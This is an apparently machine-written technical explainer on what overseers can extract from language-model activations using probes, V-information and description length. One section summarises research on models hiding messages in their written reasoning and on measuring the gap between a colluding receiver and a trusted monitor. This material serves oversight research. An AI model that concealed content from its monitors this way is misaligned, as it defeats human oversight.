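# What a model encodes and what an overseer can extract from its activations

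## What does it mean for a model's activations to contain information?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text through a long series of calculations, and its activations are the intermediate results. Anyone who runs the model can record them. An overseer, meaning a person or system that tries to learn about the model's internal state, might use them to detect that the model has written something it represents as false, or that training left it with a trait its answers don't reveal. But activations are hard to interpret. They can contain a property that the overseer's tool cannot detect, and a tool can also detect a property that has no effect on what the model goes on to write.

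Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes each layer as adding its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Researchers mostly study the vectors in this stream.

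### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic questions to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each question listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others each differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half of the questions, and its answers can't be used to tell which conclusions are valid.

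The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights using examples with known labels, in this case "valid" and "invalid". A probe with many weights can memorize its examples, so its score means little except on held-out data, which is not used in training. Villuri and colleagues therefore held out whole logical structures. Their questions came from 30 structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. At layer 18 the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

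AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. It depends only on how the detector ranks the cases, so a detector with a high AUROC can still get half its answers wrong if its threshold is badly chosen.

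The model's answers now give the overseer no information about the verdict, but a probe can recover nearly all of it from the activations. The question of whether the model "had" the verdict has no single answer, because it combines three claims.

### Encoded, extractable, used

A reader is any function that maps activations to a prediction or a description. A property is *encoded* in the activations if a reader with unlimited computing power and data could predict it from them. A property is *extractable* if it can be predicted by some reader in a stated family, which contains the readers that the overseer can actually use. The model *uses* the property if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the part of the activations that encodes it would change the output.

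A property can be encoded in a model's activations without being extractable. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B adding pairs of three-digit numbers. Probes at layer 5 recovered the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Because two numbers determine their sum, layer 5 also encoded the sum, but probes could reliably predict the sum's first digit only in the deep layers.

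A property can also be extractable when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had just output the wrong candidate value. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, so showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention on the activations, not just an accurate probe.

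Even when a model uses information, a particular probe may fail to extract it. The digit that Gemma writes must depend on something in its last layers. Yet Sun and colleagues fitted a probe that computed one weighted sum and rounded it to the nearest digit, and it could not predict the model's output at any layer. A probe that treated the ten digits as points around a circle predicted the output correctly about 92% of the time.

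The logic questions are a borderline case. Villuri and colleagues also measured the logit margin, the difference between the model's output scores for YES and for NO. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but every margin favored YES. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The verdict therefore affected the model's output scores but never changed its answer. Whether that counts as use depends on whether "output" means the scores or the answer.

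### Counting in bits

The claim that something is encoded has a precise form in the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The entropy of a property Y measures how uncertain it is before one has looked at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and so does the verdict on a logic question when half of the conclusions are valid. The mutual information between Y and some observation R is the amount of uncertainty that R removes:

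I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once R is known. If R is the model's answer, which is always YES, knowing R leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the mutual information is zero. If R is the activation vector at layer 18, the mutual information is at least about 0.52 bits. This bound follows from the probe's 89.8% accuracy by Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a bound on information. The true figure may be higher, because any probe gives only a lower bound and a better one might make fewer errors.

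Each of these quantities always concerns one chosen property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the term "probe" for such classifiers, gives the example of a network that checks photographs of the savannah for lions. A photograph contains a great deal of information about its pixels, but at most one bit about whether it shows a lion.

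### The data processing inequality

Where does that bit come from? It was in the photograph to begin with. The data processing inequality states that if Z is computed from Y, without any further access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model computes its activations from the input text. This computation can preserve or destroy information about a property of the text but cannot add any, so the activations contain at most as much information about that property as the text does.

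Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this. They were writing about BERT, an early transformer, and about linguists' attempts to find grammar in its activations. Suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same activations. Sentences are countable and vectors of real numbers are not, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. Then some function maps the activations back to the sentence. Applying that function is just more processing, so the sentence cannot contain more information about grammar than the activations do. The inequality already gives the opposite direction. Hence the two amounts are equal:

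I(Y; text) = I(Y; activations)

Nothing in the argument is special to grammar. It holds for any property of the text.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved what Pimentel and colleagues had assumed, for the kind of transformer behind today's chatbots. With random starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts lead to different activations with probability one. Someone can still set the weights by hand so that two prompts share the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. The team also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm then rebuilt 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, without error from the activations of GPT-2 Small at a single layer. They write that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

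Saying that activations contain information about the input is therefore a very weak claim. The proof covers networks at initialization, so even an untrained network with random weights encodes the correct answer to every logic question it is given. Its early layers encode the answer as fully as its late ones, if the vectors for all tokens are taken together. The encoding may also depend on very small differences between activations. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between the activations for two prompts was 0.001, compared with 0.62 in the last layer.

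Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* uses a thought experiment to distinguish containing information from making it usable. It involves a hard logic puzzle, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula. One imaginary box prints a satisfying assignment whenever there is one, but with two nonsense words in place of "true" and "false". Another prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The serial number identifies the puzzle, and the puzzle determines the answer, so in Shannon's sense the serial number contains the full answer. But it doesn't help anyone solve the puzzle, whereas the nonsense words need only a trivial translation.

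On this view, a network's layers reduce the work needed to extract information. In the logic experiment, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95 by layer 16, although the input text already determined every verdict. Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 1,000 categories. Linear probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers had no more information about the categories than the earlier ones, but they put it in a form that a weighted sum could pick up.

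Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. They also recognized that a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence determines its own grammar, which is a property of language, not of BERT. Their measurements partly support this. The part of speech of an English word had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23, and a plain word vector with no information about the surrounding sentence reduced it to 0.39. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the plain vectors did as well as BERT or slightly better, which the inequality rules out for the true quantities. The probes had too little data to find all the information that was there, so even an attempt to measure Shannon information measured what limited probes could extract. The paper left "ease of extraction"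 undefined. V-information, which counts only what a stated family of probes can predict, is one way to define it.

### Facts about the model itself

So far the properties in question have been properties of the input. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a public matter: a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, recovered the verdicts on the same logic questions with an AUROC of 0.99. Overseers often want to know something else, such as whether this particular model represents a statement as true, or what it was that its training rewarded. The text of the prompt does not settle such questions. The answer also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the inequality then reads

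I(Y; activations) ≤ I(Y; text, weights)

Activations can therefore contain information about the model that the text lacks.

Activations can contain information about a model's training that is absent from its input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. The method runs the versions of a model from before and after this extra training (finetuning) on random web text, subtracts one set of activations from the other over the first five tokens, and converts the average difference into words. One model had acquired a fondness for cats after finetuning only on sequences of numbers, and its difference vector yielded "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The web text was unrelated to the finetuning, so the information about cats must have come from the weights. An automated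 investigator with these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as one that could only chat with the models. These traces may be unusually easy to find, though. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removed them, and the method needs a copy of the earlier model.

The evidence is more modest for facts about what a model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the activations for a question whether a model would answer it correctly. They distinguish between public information in those activations, such as the question's topic, which any model could compute, and private information, such as whether this model's recall succeeded. If the private information matters, a model's own activations should predict its success better than another model's do. Across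 all questions, they were hardly any better. But the three models in the study were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual ones, so one model's activations could be used to predict another's success. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

If the model is fixed and its answers involve no randomness, the question's text determines whether the model answers correctly, and an unlimited reader could predict this from the text alone. That reader would in effect have to contain a copy of the model. Any overseer with a realistic set of readers still benefits from reading the activations, because it can extract more from them than from the text, even though they add no information about whether the answer will be correct.

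Overseers have four main kinds of reader. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activation values and applies a threshold. An expressive probe is a trained classifier that has more capacity than a linear probe or takes in many tokens and layers together. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, and a classifier or a person then works from those features. An activation-reading language model uses ordinary words to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them.

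## How can extractable information be defined and measured?

Whether a property is extractable depends on which readers the overseer can use, so a measure of extractable information has to be defined relative to those readers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a measure, V-information, which adapts Shannon's mutual information to readers from a specified family, V.

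### The definition

Let R be the activations and Y the property. A reader f takes R and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. It must also return probabilities when it receives no input, written f[∅], to provide a baseline for the measure.

A *predictive family* is a set of such readers that satisfies a condition called optional ignorance. For any probabilities that a reader in the family can output, the family must also contain a reader that outputs them whatever input it receives, including none. An overseer can therefore always ignore the activations, so having them never makes the best available prediction worse. Linear probes meet the condition because setting every weight to zero leaves a constant output. Most neural networks also meet it if training can change all their weights.

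The measure scores readers by log loss. A reader that gave probability p to the true value pays −log₂ p bits: nothing if it was certain, one bit if it said 50%, and 6.6 bits if it said 1%. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest expected loss in the family:

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)], over all f in V

The symbol "inf" (infimum) allows for a loss that the family can approach as closely as one likes without any member reaching it. Replacing R with ∅ gives the V-entropy H_V(Y), the lowest expected loss without the activations. V-information is the difference:

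I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-information is never negative, and it is zero if R and Y are independent. Half of the logic questions in the previous section had valid conclusions, so the lowest loss a linear probe can achieve without the activations is one bit. The V-information for linear probes is one bit minus the lowest loss that any linear probe can achieve from the activations.

Pointwise V-information is the version of V-information for single cases. It compares the probability that the best reader gives to the true value with and without the input, and its average over all cases is the V-information. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, point out that the pointwise value can be negative when the input misleads the reader about that case.

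V-information depends on the best reader in the family, which may be quite unlike the system that actually uses R. An appendix to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems with the same internal state, from which a suitable reader could perfectly recover a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The V-information is one bit for both systems, even though one always reports the bit correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

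### Familiar measures as special cases

If V contains every possible function, V-information is mutual information. To see what a smaller family loses, take any reader and split its expected loss into two parts. One is H(Y | R), the uncertainty that even an unlimited reader would have. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the number of extra bits a reader pays for stating probabilities that differ from the true ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) with a decomposition of this kind for probes. If the family can at least state the base rates of Y, it follows that

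I_V(R → Y) = I(R; Y) − (smallest average KL divergence in V)

The last term is the gap between what the activations encode and what the family can extract, in bits.

Another special case is the R² of linear regression, the share of a quantity's variance that a linear prediction explains. Suppose that Y is a number and that every reader outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance ½, centered on a linear function of R. With natural logarithms, the log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. Without R, the best center is the mean of Y, so the expected squared error is the variance of Y. Using R reduces this error to the variance that the regression leaves unexplained, a reduction equal to the regression's R² times the variance of Y.

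Adding readers to a family can lower its two entropies but never raise them, because each entropy is a minimum over the family. It can also lower the V-information. For example, suppose Y is a fair bit, R is an exact copy of Y, and every reader in the family always assigns 99% probability to one value. Without R, such a reader is wrong half the time, and its average loss is 3.3 bits. With R, the loss is almost zero, so the V-information is about 3.3 bits, although Y has only one bit of entropy. Adding a reader that always assigns 50% to each value reduces the loss without R to one bit and the V-information to 0.99 bits. A larger family is guaranteed to have at least as much V-information only if both families predict equally well without the activations. Ordinary probes with a free constant term meet this condition, because they can all output the base rates.

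### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with encrypted messages. Suppose that an eavesdropper intercepts messages encrypted with RSA, a scheme in which anyone may know the key for encrypting. With infinite computing power the eavesdropper could recover the plain text, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted message X contains everything that the plain text does about, say, the sender's plans. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted message contains almost nothing. If t is the decryption function, then

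I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decrypting the message creates V-information, even though the data processing inequality rules out creating mutual information this way. The inequality holds for unlimited readers because they can carry out any processing step themselves. A limited family of readers often can't, but the inequality still holds for the steps it can carry out. For instance, a linear probe can absorb any linear transformation of the activations, such as a rotation or stretch, into its weights, so only a nonlinear step can create V-information for it.

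Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Readers limited to feasible computations can predict such a function's output from its input, but not its input from its output.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose an activation vector stores two independent fair bits, a and b, and the property Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Together the bits determine Y, so the mutual information between the vector and Y is one bit.

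Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A good reader would need high scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the average score over the first pair is c + (w₁ + w₂)/2, and the average over the second pair is exactly the same. Call it m. The loss is a convex function of the score, meaning that its graph curves upward, so scores that differ from their average can only raise the average loss. The expected loss is therefore at least

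½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) = ½ log₂(2 + e^m + e^(−m)) ≥ ½ log₂ 4 = 1

Setting all the weights to zero achieves a loss of one bit, which is also the loss without the activations. The V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A neural network with two hidden units can do much better. One unit computes max(0, a − b) and the other computes max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Multiplying the sum by 2k and subtracting k gives a score of k when they differ and −k when they match, so the sign is always correct and the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). At k = 10 the loss is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. It approaches zero as k grows, so the infimum is zero and this family extracts the full bit.

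Now let an earlier layer store the product ab as a third coordinate. The product is 1 only when both bits are 1:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is a weighted sum of the three stored numbers, and it equals Y. Scaling it as before brings logistic regression's loss toward zero, so logistic regression now extracts one bit as well. The mutual information hasn't changed, since a and b already determined their product.

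The zero for logistic regression on the original two bits depends on the scoring rule. A linear classifier that answers 1 whenever a + b is at least 1 is wrong only for (1,1), so its accuracy is 75%, which is better than chance. But no linear classifier beats chance on log loss or on AUROC, which is exactly 0.5 for every linear score on these four cases.

### Estimating V-information from a finite sample

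In the example we know all four cases and their probabilities. An overseer has only N labeled cases. The natural estimate, Î_V, replaces both expected losses with averages over those cases and picks the readers that minimize them. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·𝓡_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The constant B limits how large a log-probability can be, so no reader can be arbitrarily confident. 𝓡_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family. To compute it, one assigns a random plus or minus sign to each case and measures how closely the readers' losses can match the signs, on average. A family that can fit pure noise has a high value, and its estimates are less reliable. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many cases.

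The bound is a worst case, and it is loose. If readers never give any answer a probability below 1%, and there are 1,200 cases (the number of logic questions), the second term alone is 0.94 bits at 90% confidence, for a property that has only one bit. Reducing that term to 0.1 bits would take about 106,000 cases.

Researchers usually fit a reader on some of the cases and measure its loss on the rest. No reader in the family can have a lower expected loss than the family's infimum, so this method tends to underestimate V-information if the starting loss is right. An estimate can still be too high or too low by chance. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, treats estimates below 0.01 bits as zero.

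### Three reasons a reader fails

When a trained reader performs badly, its expected loss on new cases from the same source splits into three parts:

loss = H(Y | R) + [H_V(Y | R) − H(Y | R)] + [loss − H_V(Y | R)]

The first part is uncertainty that no reader could remove, because the activations don't encode the answer. The two brackets belong to the reader.

The first bracket is *family failure*, which means that no member of the family fits. Logistic regression on the two stored bits is a pure case. Its loss stays at one bit no matter how many labeled cases it is trained on, and only a different family or activations from a different layer would help.

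The second bracket is *selection failure*, which occurs when a member of the family fits but the labeled data do not lead to it. Suppose the training cases for exclusive-or include (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but not (1,1). A network that computes "or" fits them as well as one that computes "exclusive or". With two bits, a few more cases almost always rule out "or", since the chance of missing (1,1) in 20 random draws is 0.3%. But activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, and when there are more coordinates than labeled cases, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Training can also stop at a poor member even when the data are plentiful. Frey and Ethayarajh note that with large families such as language models, nothing guarantees that training finds the best member.

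The formula does not include *transfer failure*, in which the selected reader fits the training cases and passes a test on held-out cases like them, but fails on cases from another source. Suppose that b is 0 in every case the overseer has collected. Then Y always equals a, and a linear probe that copies a is perfect on those cases. On new cases where b is a fair bit, the same probe is right half the time. If it is 99% confident in each prediction, its average log loss there is 3.3 bits per case, far higher than that of a reader that ignores the activations. Collecting more cases with b = 0 would not reveal the problem. Neither the V-information nor the finite-sample bound covers transfer failure, since both assume a single distribution of cases.

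An overseer can partly tell these failures apart by comparing the reader's losses on different sets of cases. A high loss on the training cases suggests that the family cannot fit them or that training stalled. A low training loss with a high loss on held-out cases from the same source indicates a selection failure. If both losses are low but the loss on cases from a new source is high, the reader may have failed to transfer, or the new activations may encode less about the property. Fitting a fresh reader on labeled cases from the new source helps distinguish these explanations.

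### Information beyond a baseline

An overseer often wants to know what activations add to a simpler baseline, such as the words in the prompt. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) showed how subtracting the baseline's V-information from that of the activations can mislead.

In Hewitt's illustration, a probe labels the parts of speech in a four-word sentence where "record" appears both as a noun and as a verb. Given only the words, the probe gets 75% right because it gives both uses of "record" the more common label. A hypothetical representation contains the part of speech only for words whose label is not the usual one. A probe on this representation gets 25% right, so subtracting the words-only baseline gives −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

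Their remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe reads B alone and the other reads B together with the activations. With log loss, the difference estimates *conditional V-information*:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the "record" example, the result is a gain of 25 points in accuracy. The exclusive-or example shows another reason to condition on a baseline. The bit b alone gives no information about Y to any family that can output the base rates. With a as the baseline, b gives one bit of information about Y to the small network but still none to logistic regression.

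Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtracting the word vectors' result from each layer's gave the first layer 0.20 bits of additional information about parts of speech and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

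The baseline can also be the entire prompt. For a fixed, deterministic model, conditional mutual information is then zero for every property, but conditional V-information can still be positive.

Even a conditional score needs to be compared with the largest gain available from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer must infer how much their true effects vary, which its input doesn't state. The probes predicted the total precision of the studies, which depends on that hidden variation. On a new distribution of data, the transformers' prediction errors rose 12 to 15 times in all but the smallest model, and the gain in R² from adding the activations to a baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear reader could gain from the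 full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data contained less information about the hidden variation. The activations supplied about 95% of the available gain in both settings, so the lower score didn't mean that the representation had stopped working.

### Counting the cost of finding the reader

V-information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best reader. A pattern that is obvious after 50 examples can have the same V-information as one that emerges only after 500,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of cases, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels.

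If they already share a reader, Alice can send the labels in a number of bits equal to the reader's total log loss. Since Bob doesn't have the trained reader, she must pay for that too. One way, the *variational code*, is to send the reader's weights explicitly. Alice saves bits by sending a weight only as precisely as the labels require. The other, the *online code*, avoids sending weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any reader. Both of them train the same reader on that block, and she uses it to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with a total cost of

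L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that the reader trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. A pattern that shows up early makes all the later blocks cheap.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" compares real part-of-speech labels with a control task, in which every word type gets a randomly chosen label that a probe can only memorize. On ELMo's word vectors, a standard probe was 93.7% accurate on the real labels and 96.3% accurate on the random ones. Description length was shorter for the real labels, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. Training for the variational code also removes units that the probe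 doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of about 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real labels and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, description length was always shorter for the real labels, but accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight.

Unlike V-information, the measure is sensitive to selection failure, because the code is long when finding a good reader in the family takes many labels. It still requires a choice of family. As Hewitt and colleagues observe, Alice and Bob have to agree on the kind of reader they will train.

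### One signal, two observers

V-information depends on the reader, so the same signal can provide more usable information to one observer than to another. Frey and Ethayarajh studied product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. For a language model, new listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information after ChatGPT's release about whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human readers found little or no change in what people could extract.

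*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) turns such a difference into a test for hidden messages. Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary, and the paper mainly addresses models that hide information in their written reasoning. The usual tests check for departures from normal text, but nobody has a reliable sample of normal model reasoning to compare against. Anwar and colleagues instead compare what two observers can do with the text: the Receiver, which may know the code, and the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

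Both attempt the same task, with and without the signal Z. For each observer, the researchers take the best expected score that its family can reach with Z and subtract the best without it. Any score will do, including accuracy, and log loss gives back ordinary V-information. (With accuracy as the score, linear readers would gain 25 percentage points from the two exclusive-or bits.) The *steganographic gap* is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

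Δ = I_rec(Z → Y) − I_sen(Z → Y)

Dividing Δ by the Receiver's gain gives the normalized gap. When both Δ and the gain are positive, the normalized gap is the share of the usable information that the Sentinel misses.

In their experiments, the gap was close to zero when the two observers could decode the same things. It grew as the researchers enciphered more of the text and shrank when the Sentinel had more time to reason. It also depended on the task, because a cipher that scrambled letters and left digits unchanged hid verbal remarks but not the numbers needed to solve a problem. The gap can be negative when a weak Sentinel does so badly without the text that it gains more from the text than the Receiver does. The method requires that both observers can receive the same signal, that testing their responses does no harm, and that any hidden content affects the task being scored.

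The definition doesn't require Z to be text. In a related comparison, *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures how much a trained linear probe and the model's own output layer each recover about the target token from a layer's activations. The output layer is applied directly to each layer, without any fitting. A positive difference means the probe recovers more than the output layer does. The paper calls what the output layer recovers "used information", but later layers may still transform what an early layer holds, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the model's answer depends on that information.

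Training may also make activations hard for an overseer to read with a particular family of predictors. Xu and colleagues studied this in fairness research, where developers train a network's representation so that an adversary, a small network, cannot predict a sensitive trait such as race or gender from it. On three standard datasets, the training worked against the kind of adversary it used, but other kinds of network could generally extract more information about the trait from the same representation.

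## Does a successful probe show that the model has the information?

If a probe predicts a property accurately on new cases, that probe can extract the property from the activations. Its accuracy doesn't establish the stronger conclusions researchers often want to draw, such as that the network computed the property or that its answers depend on it. The probe may have computed the property itself from other information in the activations, or it may detect something else that tends to occur with the property. Even a property that the activations clearly represent may not affect what the model does next.

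### How many labelings can a linear probe fit?

A linear probe looks too simple to do much work, but with thousands of weights it can fit almost any labels on a small dataset. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which can happen in 2^N ways. A linear classifier without a constant term separates the two labels with a plane through the origin. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie in one such plane. Then the number of labelings that some plane separates is

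C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), for k from 0 to d−1

The exclusive-or example from the previous section is a small check of the formula. A constant term counts as one extra dimension, so the four pairs of bits are four points in three dimensions, and C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A plane can separate 14 of the 16 labelings, all except exclusive-or and its opposite.

Activation vectors are much longer, with 4,096 numbers at each layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For 8,192 such vectors, the sum covers the first 4,096 of the 8,192 binomial coefficients for N−1 = 8,191. The coefficients are symmetric, so the first half add up to half of 2^8191. Doubling that gives 2^8191, which is exactly half of the 2^8192 possible labelings. If someone labeled the vectors by tossing a coin, a linear probe would therefore have a 50% chance of being able to fit every label. The chance falls quickly around that point,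 from about 98% for 8,000 vectors to about 1% for 8,400. For 4,096 or fewer, it is 100%.

At these sizes, a perfect score on the training cases is therefore no evidence that the model has the information, so a probe has to be scored on held-out cases.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences is less informative when they contain words whose labels it has memorized. For example, "walk" is usually a verb, so a probe that recognizes the word can label it correctly in new sentences even if the activations don't represent any grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve through this kind of memorization.

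Their real task was to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo's first layer. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random label from the same 45, so the probe had to identify the word and remember its label. Voita and Titov's experiment also used this control task. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

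A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real labels (97.3%) but much higher on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the neural network scored 92.3% on the real task and slightly higher, 93.0%, on the control. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control.

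Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the neural-network probe's part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it mostly failed to make the neural-network probes more selective.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word vectors as input, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training. However, the probe learned fewer of the random labels from the trained layer (65.2%) than from the untrained network (75.7%). Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe's accuracy there probably depended more on grammar.

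Researchers still use the method, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech labels in the same way. But control accuracy depends on the model's activations more than the original argument suggests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially under all three probing methods tested when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorizes well, or that the activations make words easy to tell apart.

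### Traces that survive removal

A different kind of control removes a signal from the activations and checks that a probe can no longer find it. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) tried this on networks that predict the properties of molecules, to find out what their activations encode about a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) apart from its composition (which atoms it has). Steier described each molecule's composition by the fractions of five elements and the total number of atoms. Steier then used linear regression to predict each activation from these six numbers and subtracted the predictions, leaving residuals that were supposed to be free of information about composition.

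As a test, Steier trained probes to predict average atomic mass from the residuals. The probes should have failed, because composition alone determines average atomic mass. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, did fail, with an R² of about −0.003. On held-out cases, R² is negative when a probe does worse than guessing the mean. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals.

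The trees were using nonlinear traces of composition. Suppose that molecules have 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms with equal probability, and that one activation stores the square of that number, which is 0, 1 or 9. If we predict the activation from the number of atoms with the best linear fit and subtract that prediction, the residuals are 6/7, −9/7 and 3/7. Their correlation with the number of atoms is zero, so a linear probe finds nothing. But the three residuals are different, so a decision tree with two thresholds can recover the number perfectly.

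Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. The scores are certainly wrong as measures of geometry, but the information was still encoded, because the regression had removed only the part that linear probes can extract. The ridge score isn't a discovery about the networks either, since the linear probe was bound to fail whatever the activations contained. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, and regression residuals are uncorrelated with any such sum on the data used to fit them.

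### Baselines for correlates

A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the label. In Steier's data, composition alone explained about 87% of the variance in polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, so a probe on the raw activations could score very well without detecting any geometry. An *input-only baseline* shows how well a predictor can do from such features of the input, without the network's activations. A probe's score means little without this baseline for comparison.

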